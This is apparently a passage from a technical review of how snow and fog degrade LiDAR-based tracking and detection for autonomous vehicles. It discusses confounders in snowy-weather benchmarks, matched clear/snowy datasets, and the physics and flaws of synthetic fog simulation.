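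A vehicle also has to follow objects from one scan to the next. Zhao and colleagues studied trackers that receive the box around one car or pedestrian in the first scan and must find the same object in all later ones. They made KITTI-A and nuScenes-A by adding rain, fog and snow, at five levels each, to clear-weather recordings, and tested five trackers. The main score, success, measures how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, from 0 to 100.

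On KITTI-A, the trackers lost 34 to 43% of their success on cars in rain and snow, and 18 to 24% in fog. For pedestrians, the losses were small in rain and snow but reached 57 to 70% in fog. (The paper's tables list the share of success lost, although its formula for "degradation rate" gives the share kept.) KITTI-C, which simulates fog with the same method that Zhao and colleagues used, shows the same odd pattern for pedestrians.

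The losses hardly depend on how severe the weather is. MBPTrack, the most accurate tracker on clear scans, drops from 73.7 to 49.3 on cars in the lightest rain and to 48.6 in the heaviest. On nuScenes-A it drops from 62.4 to between 38 and 40 in all fifteen versions, from the lightest fog to the heaviest snow. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger losses on nuScenes to its sparser, 32-channel scans. Sparse scans might make a tracker more sensitive to weather, but they do not explain why all fifteen versions lead to nearly the same score. Some step common to all the versions probably causes most of the loss. Running the conversion with the weather set to zero would test this, and any synthetic benchmark should include that control.

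Zhao and colleagues tested trackers trained on nuScenes in real snow, using CADC-SOT, whose LiDAR also has 32 channels. MBPTrack's success on cars was 35.8 in light snow, 41.7 in medium, 45.8 in heavy and 41.6 in extreme snow. Its success on pedestrians rose from 29.6 in light snow to 60.1 in heavy snow, then fell to 22.8 in extreme snow, but the heavy and extreme figures are based on only 179 and 150 tracks. Snow on the road made almost no difference.

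Heavy snow is unlikely to help a tracker, so the rise in scores probably has other causes. Zhao and colleagues had removed every scan in which the target had fewer than 10 points, which excluded many of the cases where snow did the most harm. The drives at each snow level also covered different streets and cars. *Beyond the Snowflakes* reports the same rise for detectors on CADC and WADS-3D, and attributes it to cars that happened to have more LiDAR points in the snowier scans.

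## Checking that the loss comes from the weather

Trackers and detectors have scored higher in recordings with more snow, even though snow should make cars harder to detect. A score on snowy scans also depends on where the test car drove, which sensor it carried, how far away the other cars were and how well annotators labelled them. Anything that changes along with the weather and affects the score is a *confounder*. It can make the loss from the weather look larger or smaller than it is, or make it look like a gain.

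Suppose a team records a clear drive on a main road, where most cars are far away, and a snowy drive in a residential street, where most are close. The invented figures below show how many cars the detector finds.

| Distance | Clear drive | Snowy drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| 30–60 m | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All cars | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

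Snow lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points at either distance, but the overall rate is 14 points higher in snow because the two drives had different mixes of near and far cars. If both drives had had equal numbers of near and far cars, the detector would have found 70% of them in clear weather and 60% in snow.

### Roads, sensors and labels

Many tests change the place and the sensor along with the weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* trained PV-RCNN on 4,000 clear scans from KITTI or nuScenes and tested it on snowy scans from CADC. Replacing half of the training scans with snowy ones from CADC raised AP sharply for every class. The CADC scans added snow to the training data, but also a different sensor, the streets of Waterloo and the cars there, which are larger on average than KITTI's. A comparison with clear scans from the same test vehicle would have shown how much of the gain was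 due to snow.

Labels differ in quality too. RADIATE, a dataset recorded in several kinds of weather, has only 2D boxes in the radar's coordinates. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception*, explain that its sensors are not synchronized, so the boxes shift when converted to the LiDAR's coordinates. They had to reconstruct 3D boxes before they could use the data. If a label is misplaced, a detector can place its box exactly on the car and still fail the IoU threshold. In heavy snow, annotators may also overlook a car, and the evaluation then doesn't count a miss if the detector fails to find it.

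### Scores that rise with snowfall

Yiming Yang and Jeremy Bos looked for confounders of this kind in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. They built WADS-3D from 2,050 full-circle WADS scans. KITTI's format covers only the view ahead, so they used each scan twice by rotating it, producing 4,100 frames with 30,104 labelled cars. They left out pedestrians and cyclists because the snowy scenes contained too few of them.

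Yang and Bos tested five detectors on WADS-3D, all trained only on clear KITTI scans: SECOND, Voxel R-CNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A². CADC's LiDAR has 32 channels instead of 64, so they first fine-tuned the detectors on half of the CADC scans with the snow filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

Yang and Bos graded snowfall by counting the weather points in the forward view with two filters. DSOR picks out points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, and LIOR then keeps only the faint ones as snow. The counts ranged from 764 to 19,386 per frame in WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 in CADC. They set the snowfall levels so that each contained about the same number of cars.

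AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors on WADS-3D and, less steadily, on CADC. Yang and Bos then ran an *ablation*, repeating the test with one element removed, in this case the weather points. Filtering these out improved AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D (it is unclear from the wording whether this means AP points or a percentage relative to the AP before filtering) and made almost no difference on CADC. AP still rose with snowfall on both datasets after filtering.

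The ablation compares results on the same scans with and without the filter, so the cars, their distances and any snow lying on them stay the same. The gain on WADS-3D is therefore good evidence that falling snow harms KITTI-trained detectors, even though they scored best where the most snow fell. The gain doesn't capture the whole harm, because a filter cannot restore echoes that flakes have blocked or weakened.

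Yang and Bos infer from the contrast with CADC that detectors tolerate moderate clutter but not the denser clutter of WADS-3D. The detectors' training could explain the contrast equally well. Those tested on CADC had been trained on scans from the same three days of winter driving, while those tested on WADS-3D had been trained without any scans of snowy roads or from that model of LiDAR. The amount of clutter differed less than the training did, with weather points making up 6.7% of the average scan in CADC and 9.0% in WADS-3D.

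### What made the cars easier to find

The detectors missed fewer cars in the snowier scans, while the number of false boxes fluctuated. Yang and Bos therefore trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a detector would find a car, given the car's distance, size, number of points, intensity and surroundings. They calculated how much each property contributed to the predictions. On WADS-3D, the number of points and the distance together accounted for 40 to 50% and snowfall for less than 3%. On CADC, the number of points alone accounted for about 55%, followed by the mean intensity of the car's points at 18%.

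The small contribution of snowfall is weaker evidence than it seems, because snow that causes misses by removing points would look unimportant in this analysis. If flakes block half of a car's points and the detector misses the car, the low point count already predicts the miss, so knowing the snowfall adds nothing.

Yang and Bos next checked whether the cars' properties changed with the snowfall level. The table gives the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, and the p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The published p-values are consistent with ten snowfall levels on WADS-3D and fifteen on CADC, and the 95% intervals use those counts in the standard formula (Fisher's transformation).

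| Dataset | Property of the cars | r with snowfall level | p-value | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADS-3D | Points per car | 0.820 | 0.004 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| WADS-3D | Distance | −0.282 | 0.43 | −0.77 to 0.42 |
| CADC | Points per car | 0.733 | 0.002 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| CADC | Mean intensity | 0.694 | 0.004 | 0.28 to 0.89 |

Cars in snowier scans had more points, which explains the higher scores, but the reason they had more points is less clear. Nearer cars have more points, and Yang and Bos conclude from the distance row that the cars in snowier scans were not simply closer. However, ten levels are too few to rule that out, as the interval includes a correlation as strong as −0.77.

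Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the snowfall levels are independent. WADS comes in sequences of about 100 consecutive scans, so the 2,050 scans used for WADS-3D would come from about twenty short recordings. Most of the scans at one snowfall level could therefore come from two or three streets.

The filters also introduce errors, since DSOR, like DROR, deletes real objects. In tests by Kurup and Bos, 35% of the points DSOR removed were not snow, and beyond 20 m these included tree-tops, poles and overhead power lines. LIOR should keep the brighter objects, but a street lined with bare trees may still receive a higher snowfall grade than an open road in the same weather.

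### Snow lying on the cars

Yang and Bos offer three hypotheses for how snow itself could make cars easier to detect. One is that snow smooths the scene by covering hedges and ragged verges, so a car stands out more clearly. This should reduce false detections most of all, but those did not fall steadily.

Snowflakes in the air might also add points to a car, because a LiDAR with an error of a few centimetres cannot separate a flake from the door just behind it. Heavier snowfall would then put more points inside the car's box. The trend remained after filtering, which counts against this explanation, but a filter that removes isolated points would miss flakes right beside a door.

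The remaining hypothesis is that snow changes how the car's surface reflects the pulse. Car paint is smooth, so a pulse that strikes it at a shallow angle reflects away from the sensor. Snow scatters light in all directions, so a covered car should return more and stronger echoes. *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Yang and Bos, 2026) compared snow-covered and clean vehicles using four LiDARs, and found that snow increased both the number of points and their intensity. The snow also enlarged the vehicle, but this probably contributes less, since 10 cm of snow on a car 1.5 m tall adds only about 7% to its outline from the side.

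The controlled experiment shows that a layer of snow can make a car easier to see, but not that this caused the rising scores on the road. The filters count flakes in the air at one moment, while the layer on a parked car depends on conditions over the preceding hours, and a moving car sheds much of its snow. Counting the snow-covered cars at each snowfall level would test the explanation directly. None of the results apply to pedestrians, who rarely stand still long enough to collect a layer, and Yang and Bos leave smaller targets to future work.

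### Large drops in pooled data and in a chamber

*Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study with the opposite result. According to *Beyond the Snowflakes*, it found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% under heavy snow. Its test data, called MSP, combine scans from the Boreas, CADC, RADIATE and WADS datasets. *DVIOR* (2025), which presents another snow filter, describes MSP as a selection of existing snowy scans with new labels on the snow points.

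Pooling CADC and WADS provides more scans and a wider range of snowfall, but it also mixes sensors. The WADS LiDAR has twice as many channels as CADC's, so it hits more flakes in the same snowfall. If a tester sorted the pooled scans by their number of weather points, the heavy levels would tend to fill with WADS scans and the light ones with CADC scans. Comparing the levels would then partly compare two sensors, two regions and two teams of annotators. Yang and Bos criticise the pooled study on these grounds. Their objection makes it hard to attribute the 50% figure to snow, but it doesn't show that the true loss is small.

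A climatic chamber removes most of these confounders. In *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026), researchers at Ontario Tech University pointed a 905 nm Livox LiDAR at a target while a snow gun filled the room. They counted the points on the target as a percentage of the number in dry air. The percentage fell faster when the snow was heavier or when they tilted the sensor. The LiDAR scanned through a plexiglass plate that faced the snow, so snow on the plate probably caused part of the loss.

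The chamber result is compatible with the road results. Snow in the air or on the sensor window reduces the number of LiDAR points returned from a car, and snow on the car can increase it. A road test measures the combined effect of these and every other difference between the drives.

### The same roads with and without snow

Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, tried to isolate the effect of snow in real driving data. Their dataset, CADC+, pairs each of CADC's 74 labelled snowy drives with a clear-weather drive. They chose the clear drives from more than 400 recordings made by the same test car in and around Waterloo, on four days in 2018 that fell between the snowy days. Some pairs were recorded only a day apart. Most other clear-weather datasets show summer scenes, so comparing them with CADC would mix the effects of snow and season.

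A car never drives a route twice at the same speed, so scans taken at regular time intervals fall in different places. Tang and colleagues therefore marked equally spaced points along every route. For each pair of drives they calculated the coverage, the fraction of points on the snowy route within a distance θ of a point on the clear route. With a small θ, only a drive in the same lane counts as a match, while with a larger θ a drive in the next lane also counts. Their first choice was a clear drive that covered the whole snowy route at the smallest θ, and their second was one that covered at least 95% of it at some larger θ. Where several drives qualified, they chose by eye and favoured those with more varied traffic.

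Of the 74 snowy drives, 21 had no close match in clear weather. For 15 of these, Tang and colleagues substituted a similar place, such as a different car park. They matched the other six by type of traffic, for example by pairing a campus crossing full of students with a busy city crossing. In the dataset, the number of points per box and the number of objects per scan have almost the same distribution in both kinds of weather. Cars drive a little faster in the clear-weather half, and fewer of them are parked.

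Tang and colleagues ran their tests with VoxelNeXt, a detector that merges five successive scans before it looks for cars. Human annotators had labelled only every tenth clear training scan, so the team used the same share of the snowy labels. They also trained versions with extra labels. For these, a first detector labelled the remaining scans, and a second learned from the human boxes and the first detector's most reliable ones. The table shows AP for cars by the easier of two standards from the Waymo dataset.

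| Training scans | AP in clear weather | AP in snow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.51 | 64.16 | 9.4 |
| Snowy | 69.16 | 67.39 | 1.8 |
| Clear, with extra labels | 74.46 | 67.88 | 6.6 |
| Snowy, with extra labels | 73.06 | 70.78 | 2.3 |

Without the extra labels, the clear-trained detector scores 9.4 points lower in snow than in clear weather. Training on snowy scans recovers 3.2 of those points. The remaining 6.1 are the difference between the clear-trained detector's score in clear weather and the snow-trained detector's score in snow. With the extra labels, the loss is 6.6 points, of which snowy training recovers 2.9. Some of the loss thus comes from unfamiliarity with snow, which training can reduce, and the rest from snowy scans being harder even for a detector trained on them. The snow-trained detector's gap of 1.8 points between clear weather and snow is misleading by itself,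 because more than half of the reduction from 9.4 comes from its lower score in clear weather.

This is the best available estimate of how much snow reduces a detector's performance on ordinary roads, but the snowy and clear data are imperfectly matched. The snow-trained detector had also learned from scans of the campus and the car parks, while the clear half has other places instead, so some of the points it recovers may come from familiarity with those locations. The snowy test scans come from only 14 drives, and Tang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals.

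If snow lying on cars added many points, cars in CADC should have clearly more points than cars in the clear half of CADC+, which covers the same roads, but they do not. Falling snow may have removed about as many points as the lying snow added, or some cars in the clear half may still have had snow on them from earlier days. The published curves also use a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000 points, on which a rise of 10% would barely show. Lying snow is still a plausible cause of the rising scores, but differences between the streets could also have caused them.

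New winter datasets still tend to lack clear-weather scans for comparison. For example, Aksoy (2026), in *Release of Snowy Scenes*, announced more than 5,000 labelled LiDAR scans with 221,000 boxes, all recorded in snowy conditions in Finland.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

A team with its own test vehicle can control more than Tang and colleagues could with existing recordings.

1. Drive the same route with the same sensor three times: while snow is falling, just after it stops, and once the roads and parked cars are clear. The first two laps differ mainly in the snow in the air, and the last two in the snow on the ground and on the cars. Before each lap, scan a fixed board to check that the sensor's window is clean.

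2. Label parked cars in the clear lap and copy their boxes to the snowy laps, removing any car that has since left. A car that the snow hides completely then still counts as a miss. For moving cars, use the camera and neighbouring scans to fill in boxes that a single scan doesn't support.

3. Compare scores within distance bands, and give each band the same weight in every condition. In the invented example at the start, this alone turns a gain of 14 points back into a loss of ten.

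4. Match the number of points per car in a separate analysis. Distance does not depend on the weather, but the number of points does, so matching on it hides part of the effect. Suppose a car at 40 m has 60 points in clear weather and 30 in snow. Its match by point count would be a clear-weather car with 30 points, perhaps 57 m away, and the loss of half the points would vanish from the result. The comparison by distance gives the total loss. The one that also matches point counts shows whether clutter or distorted shapes still cause misses when the cars have equally many points.

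5. Remove the weather points and run the detector again. Apply the same filter to the clear scans, because any loss there is damage that the filter does to real objects. Where human labels mark the falling snow, as in WADS, use them instead of a filter. A cleaned snowy scan is still not a clear one. When Tang and colleagues trained VoxelNeXt on snowy scans cleaned by the neural network LiSnowNet, it scored 68.82 in real clear weather. Training on the uncleaned scans gave 69.16, and training on real clear scans 73.51.

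6. Calculate an uncertainty interval by resampling whole drives. Draw as many drives as the test contains, at random and with repeats, keep each snowy drive together with its clear partner, and recompute the difference in AP. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Train the detector several times as well, since its score varies between runs.

Resampling single scans would make the interval far too narrow, because neighbouring scans show the same cars. If scores from the same drive have correlation ρ, then n scans in drives of m scans each carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent scans. With 14 drives of 100 scans and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,400 scans are equivalent to about 46 independent ones. Recording twice as many drives would double the equivalent number, but recording twice as many scans per drive would hardly change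 it.

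## Adding synthetic fog to clear-weather scans

Traffic differs between any two drives along the same road, so even a carefully matched comparison leaves some doubt about the effect of the weather. Adding simulated fog to a clear scan avoids this problem because only the fog changes. However, the simulated fog may not resemble real fog, and the resemblance is hard to check.

Mohamed and Huang (2026) state in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that there is a standard formula for adding fog to camera images but not to LiDAR scans. Their tool adds fog to both, using the method of Hahner and colleagues for LiDAR. This method calculates the object's echo, weakened by the fog, and the echo from the fog itself, then records the one with the higher peak as the point.

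### The received signal

The underlying sensor model comes from Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*, who needed it to reproduce fog echoes on a laboratory test rig. A laser pulse lasts tens of nanoseconds, so the light that arrives at any one moment is a mixture. Some of it left early and travelled farther, and some left late and turned back sooner. The model adds up all these contributions:

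P(R) = C ∫ S(t) H(R − ct/2) dt, with t running from 0 to 2R/c

Here S(t) is the power sent at time t after the start of the pulse. Light sent at that time and received at the moment corresponding to range R must have turned back at range R − ct/2, and H is the strength of the scene's response there. This kind of sum is called a convolution.

| Symbol | Meaning | Setting used by Hahner and colleagues |
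|---|---|---|
| P(R) | Received power at the moment that corresponds to range R | Calculated every 10 cm |
| R₀ | Distance of the solid object | Taken from the clear scan |
| i | Intensity of the point | Taken from the clear scan |
| S₀ | Peak power of the pulse | Not needed separately |
| C | Constant for the receiver's size and optical losses | Not needed separately |
| τ | Width of the pulse at half its peak power | 20 ns |
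| ξ(R) | Share of the lit area that the receiver can see at range R | Rises from 0 to 1 within the first 2 m |
| α | Attenuation coefficient | 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.06 per metre |
| β | Backscatter coefficient, the light returned by each metre of fog | 0.046/MOR |
| β₀ | Reflectivity constant of the solid object | 10⁻⁶/π |

The pulse has the shape S(t) = S₀ sin²(πt/2τ) from t = 0 to 2τ, which is 40 ns. Its echo from a flat wall is therefore spread over cτ, about 6 m, and peaks 3 m behind the leading edge.

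The scene response H(R) is exp(−2αR) ξ(R)/R² multiplied by the reflectivity at range R. The exponential accounts for light lost on the way there and back, and 1/R² for the echo weakening as it spreads with distance. The factor ξ(R) is needed because many sensors have the laser and receiver side by side, which puts the beam outside the receiver's field of view immediately in front of the housing.

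### Hard and soft targets

A car or a wall is a *hard target*. It reflects light at a single distance R₀, with strength β₀, so its echo keeps the shape of the pulse. In clear weather the peak of this echo is CS₀β₀/R₀². Fog multiplies it by exp(−2αR₀) and changes nothing else, so the intensity of the object in fog is simply

hard echo = i × exp(−2αR₀)

Fog is a *soft target*, meaning that it reflects a little light at every distance between the sensor and the object, with strength β per metre. The model ignores any fog behind the object. The fog's echo is the sum of these small reflections, each weakened over the distance it travels and spread out in time by the pulse. No exact formula exists for the sum, so Hahner and colleagues calculate it numerically. According to Hahner's *LiDAR fog simulation*, the public code stores the results in lookup tables, so adding fog during training does not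 require repeating the integration for millions of points.

Write F for the highest value of this sum before it is multiplied by C, S₀ and β. The fog's peak is then CS₀βF. The makers of a LiDAR do not publish C or S₀, but the clear scan supplies their product. If the recorded intensity i is proportional to the peak power, then i = CS₀β₀/R₀², and so CS₀ = iR₀²/β₀. Substituting this gives

soft echo = i × R₀² × (β/β₀) × F

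### The algorithm

For each point in the clear scan, the program does the following.

1. Calculate the distance R₀ from the point's coordinates.
2. Calculate the hard echo.
3. Calculate the fog's response every 10 cm from the sensor to R₀, and note its highest value F and the range at which this occurs.
4. Calculate the soft echo.
5. If the soft echo is stronger, move the point along its beam to the range of the fog's peak, multiplied by a random factor, and give it the intensity of the soft echo. Otherwise leave the point where it is and give it the intensity of the hard echo.

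The random factor is 2 to the power p, where p is drawn evenly between −1 and 1, so it lies between one half and two. Without it, all the fog points would form a neat circle around the car. (The algorithm puts a fog point at the top of the fog's peak, but the point from a solid object at the leading edge of its echo, 3 m earlier. Fog points therefore lie about 3 m too far out before the random factor is applied.)

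After processing every point, the program stretches the intensities so that they again fill the range from 0 to 255. Hahner and colleagues do this because the Velodyne HDL-64E adjusts its gain by an unpublished rule and always delivers intensities over the full range.

### A worked example

Dividing the soft echo by the hard echo gives

ratio = (β/β₀) × F × R₀² × exp(2αR₀)

The fog point replaces the object's point when this ratio is above 1. Most backscatter comes from the first few metres, so F hardly changes once the object is well beyond them, and the ratio grows as R₀² exp(2αR₀). For example, if α is 0.06 per metre (a visibility of about 50 m) and a wall moves from 10 m to 30 m away, R₀² grows by a factor of 9 and the exponential by a factor of exp(2.4), or about 11. The fog's echo therefore becomes about 99 times as strong relative to the wall's.

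Finding where the ratio passes 1 requires ξ(R). Hahner and colleagues say only that the overlap is complete within 2 m, so for the next table ξ is assumed to rise steadily from 0 at 1 m to 1 at 2 m. The object has an intensity of 100 in the clear scan, and the figures are from before the final stretching.

| Distance of object | Hard echo | Soft echo | Ratio | Recorded point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
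| 10 m | 30 | 0.06 | 0.002 | Object |
| 20 m | 9.1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | Object |
| 30 m | 2.7 | 0.52 | 0.2 | Object |
| 40 m | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.1 | Fog |
| 60 m | 0.07 | 2.1 | 28 | Fog |

The changeover comes at about 39 m. Any point farther away becomes a fog point roughly 2.6 to 10.4 m from the sensor. A street lined with houses 15 m away would keep nearly all its points, while a scan of an open field would fill with fog points close to the car. The real scan with the hill on one side and open land on the other shows the same pattern, which the algorithm reproduces without any rule about open space. The changeover distance also depends little on the assumed overlap. If the overlap were complete at 1 m, F would almost double, but the changeover would move only from 39 m to 36 m.

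The same calculation for the other fog densities is less reassuring.

| α (per metre) | MOR | Points become fog points beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | about 290 m |
| 0.01 | 300 m | about 170 m |
| 0.02 | 150 m | about 96 m |
| 0.03 | 100 m | about 69 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | about 39 m |

The STF dataset has no 3D boxes beyond 80 m, and its main LiDAR reaches about 100 m. For four of the six values of α used in training (the five in the table and zero), the simulation therefore changes the points' intensities but moves hardly any of them. A developer who wants a detector to learn about false points in fog should check how many of the augmented scans contain any.

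The table may also help explain the strange collapse of pedestrian scores in KITTI-C's fog. If Dong and colleagues used this algorithm with these settings, their mildest fog moves no points, so the detectors must be reacting to altered intensities, which may not be on the scale they were trained on. Running the benchmark with the original intensities restored would show whether the altered intensities cause the collapse.

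### The earlier model fitted to a fog chamber

The creators of STF had already simulated LiDAR fog before Hahner and colleagues did. In the supplement to their paper, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, start from the greatest distance at which the sensor can detect a given object:

d(max) = ln((i + g)/n) / 2α

Here i is the clear-weather intensity, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, g is the gain that the sensor adds, and n is the noise floor, below which the sensor registers nothing. (The printed formula has the fraction upside down and would give negative distances.) They chose g and n to match the distances at which the sensor stopped detecting boards of 90% reflectivity in a fog chamber. For the HDL-64 S3D, the model used on the STF car, g is 0.45 and n is 0.04. At 50 m visibility, the formula gives a maximum range of 30 m for the brightest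 objects and 20 m for the darkest.

A point within d(max) keeps its position but loses intensity. A point beyond d(max) may disappear, move to a fog point at a distance of 0.69/α, or move to d(max). The chance that it disappears is exp(−α × d(max)), which does not depend on the fog's density because d(max) is inversely proportional to α. This chance is 17% for the brightest points and 30% for the darkest.

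| | Chamber-fitted model | Hahner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A point on an object is lost when | its echo falls below a fixed noise floor | its echo falls below the fog's |
| Do bright objects stay visible farther away? | Yes | No |
| Distance of fog points at 50 m visibility | 12 m | About 2.6 to 10.4 m |
| Distance of fog points at 300 m visibility | 69 m | None within the sensor's range |
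| Intensity of fog points | Half of full scale | Varies with the object behind |
| Can points disappear? | Yes | No |
| Fog density | Varies with direction and time | The same everywhere |

The rule of 0.69/α gives the distance at which half of the light remains after travelling one way. It places fog points farther from the car as the fog thins, although backscatter is strongest close to the sensor at any density.

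Hahner and colleagues applied both simulations to the same scan at seven fog densities. Both weakened the intensities similarly, but the chamber-fitted version showed apparent fog points only at visibilities below about 25 m, which does not match real scans. The published pseudocode should produce some at 50 m too, so the code they ran may differ from it. Bijelic and colleagues warn that they validated the LiDAR model only for visibilities up to 50 m, whereas visibility in light fog can be as high as 1,000 m.

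On two counts the older model is the more realistic one. It deletes points, and it lets the fog vary by adding sine waves to α across the horizontal angle and the height. The waves shift over time, so that the point cloud wobbles as it does in drifting fog or exhaust fumes. (The pseudocode adds only the absolute value of each wave, so the average fog is thicker than the stated α.)

Mohamed and Huang describe a method by Teufel and colleagues that randomly deletes points or moves them towards the sensor, with probabilities that follow exponential curves. Learned methods use neural networks to translate clear scans into foggy ones, or predict a sensor's range from measurements. Mohamed and Huang consider many of them inaccurate in distance and intensity, or too dependent on training data from a particular setting. WeatherNet, a network that removes points caused by weather, has its own modified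 fog model.

### One reflectivity for every object

The intensity i cancels out of the ratio, so whether a point becomes a fog point depends only on its distance and on α. In the simulation, a black tyre and a reflective number plate at the same distance therefore vanish together. However, Li and colleagues' tests in the French fog chamber found that dark surfaces need many times the visibility that retroreflectors need to be detected. Simulated fog can hide a whole car beyond the changeover distance, but it can't remove the dark half of a pedestrian first, and a detector would most need to learn partial losses of this kind.

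The cause is that the algorithm works out CS₀ separately for each point. CS₀ describes the sensor, so it should be the same for every beam. But the algorithm assumes that all objects have the same reflectivity, so it treats a bright point as though it came from a stronger laser pulse. This makes fog in front of a traffic sign look brighter than fog in front of a hedge. Distance can also distort the fog's brightness. Some sensors already correct their intensities for distance, and multiplying these by R₀² makes a fog point four times as bright if the object behind it is twice as far away. A network could use these clues to recognise simulated fog without learning anything about real fog.

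The value of β₀ also needs caution because it is not a physical reflectivity. A matt surface that reflects a share Γ of the light has β₀ = Γ/π, so the setting as printed gives a Γ of one millionth. However, the printed formula for the hard echo omits a factor of 2/c, which comes from integrating over time instead of distance and is included in the fog's integral. Restoring that factor raises Γ to about 150, whereas a perfect white matt surface would have a Γ of 1. With a realistic Γ of 0.2, fog at 50 m visibility would return a stronger echo than a car only 10 m away, and real sensors do better than that.

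Hahner and colleagues tuned β₀ by trial until the intensities looked like those in STF's real foggy scans. The constant probably compensates for the way the Velodyne suppresses nearby echoes. It is therefore specific to one sensor model, and it works only if the program measures time in seconds. Hahner's software can display simulated fog on ten datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo, but Hahner notes it works best on STF.

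### Gain, missing points and patchy fog

Stretching the intensities can also make nearby objects look brighter in fog than in clear air. Suppose the brightest point in a scan, at 255, is a sign 10 m away. In fog with α = 0.06 it drops to 77, and the program multiplies all intensities by 3.3 to bring it back to 255. A car 5 m away with an intensity of 40 drops to 22 and then rises to 73, nearly twice its clear-air value. This may be right for the HDL-64E, which behaves roughly this way, but it is wrong for a sensor with calibrated intensities, and a developer simulating one should leave the step out. Internal settings also affect what a LiDAR detects in fog, and Bijelic and colleagues investigated in their chamber tests how far tuning them improves performance.

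The printed algorithm never deletes a point, so the foggy scan has as many points as the clear one. A real sensor records nothing when both the object's echo and the fog's echo are below its noise floor. In the STF team's chamber recordings, Bijelic and colleagues found that visibilities below 50 m limited the LiDAR to about 25 m. By the calculation above, the simulation keeps objects visible out to 39 m at a visibility of 50 m, and to about 22 m at a visibility of 25 m. The chamber-fitted formula gives at most 30 m and 15 m for the same visibilities. The simulation therefore keeps weak echoes from cars in the middle distance that a real sensor would lose, because it has no noise floor. A user can add a noise floor by deleting every point whose stronger echo is below a threshold, but must do so before stretching the intensities.

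The algorithm also adds no fog points where the clear scan had no point. A beam that passes over a field into the sky returns nothing in clear weather, so the algorithm has nothing to move, but in real fog that beam may return a fog point. The simulation therefore misses some of the backscatter in open directions, where it is most visible.

The assumption that fog is uniform has the largest effect. For a car 30 m away, uniform fog with α = 0.02 and a fog bank with α = 0.12 over the first 5 m, followed by clear air, both reduce the car's echo to 30% of its clear-air strength. But the bank is six times as dense where backscatter matters most, and its backscatter peak is about four times as high. No single value of α describes both fogs, and a roadside visibility meter might record either.

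Ikeda and colleagues criticise the uniform model for this reason, and their measurements with a fog machine show how inaccurate it can be. If uniform fog halves the echo from a car 15 m away, α is 0.023, and the algorithm would keep every object within about 85 m. In their fog banks, with similar losses, the car produced the strongest peak on only about a quarter of the rays aimed at it. The comparison is rough because their sensor counts single photons and differs from a Velodyne in many other ways, but sensor differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

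Ikeda and colleagues' simulator replaces uniform fog with a plume. The fog drifts across the line of sight from a source at the side, thins as it spreads and towards its edges, and fluctuates randomly at several scales. A rendering program traces light through the plume, including light scattered by several droplets in turn, which Hahner and colleagues' model omits. A model of the receiver then converts the light into photon counts, allowing for the brief period after each photon when a detector cannot register another. Ikeda and colleagues generated 12,000 frames this way from virtual towns and reserved their 7,527 real frames for testing. However, the simulator produces complete waveforms for one experimental sensor, so it cannot simply be applied to existing point clouds.

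### Whether droplet size matters

Hahner and colleagues take β = 0.046/MOR from Rasshofer and colleagues. Since α is about 3/MOR, the ratio of backscatter to attenuation is the same for every fog. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, object that real fogs have droplets of different sizes. They calculate α and β from Mie theory, which describes how a sphere scatters light of a wavelength comparable to its size or smaller. For each droplet diameter, the theory gives the light removed from the beam and the light sent straight back. They weight these by the number of droplets of each diameter and add them up to get the two coefficients.

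Strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, is modelled with 20 droplets per cubic centimetre and a most common droplet radius of 10 micrometres. For moderate advection fog, the most common radius is 8 micrometres. Moderate fog is also modelled with an alternative size distribution, the Junge (power-law) distribution.

| Fog | α | β by the visibility rule | β by Mie theory | Mie β divided by α |
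|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, gamma distribution | 0.0290 | 0.0011 | 0.0202 | 0.70 |
| Moderate, gamma distribution | 0.0187 | 0.00057 | 0.0129 | 0.69 |
| Moderate, Junge distribution | 0.0262 | not given | 0.0191 | 0.73 |

Mie theory appears to raise the backscatter about 18-fold in strong fog, so the simulated scans contain many more fog points. Two problems account for most of this increase. Shinde and colleagues apply the visibility rule with an MOR of 40 m, but α = 0.029 corresponds to an MOR of 103 m, for which the rule gives a β of 0.00045. The Mie value also seems to cover scattering in all directions, while the LiDAR formula needs the amount per steradian, the unit of solid angle. Dividing the Mie value of 0.0202 by 4π gives 0.0016, about 3.6 times the rule's value. With the other settings unchanged, the corrected Mie value would move the changeover from about 71 m to 57 m, while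 the uncorrected value would move it to 32 m.

The last column of the table gives more direct evidence against the argument for using droplet sizes. The ratio of backscatter to attenuation varies by only about 6% across the three fogs. Once α is known, the choice among these size distributions hardly affects β, so a fixed rule with a different constant would be enough. Fogs with much smaller droplets might behave differently, but Shinde and colleagues do not test any.

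A better value for β would not improve the simulation by itself. β and β₀ affect the ratio of the two echoes only through their quotient, β/β₀, and Hahner and colleagues fitted β₀ to real scans using the old β, so β₀ has to be fitted again whenever β changes.

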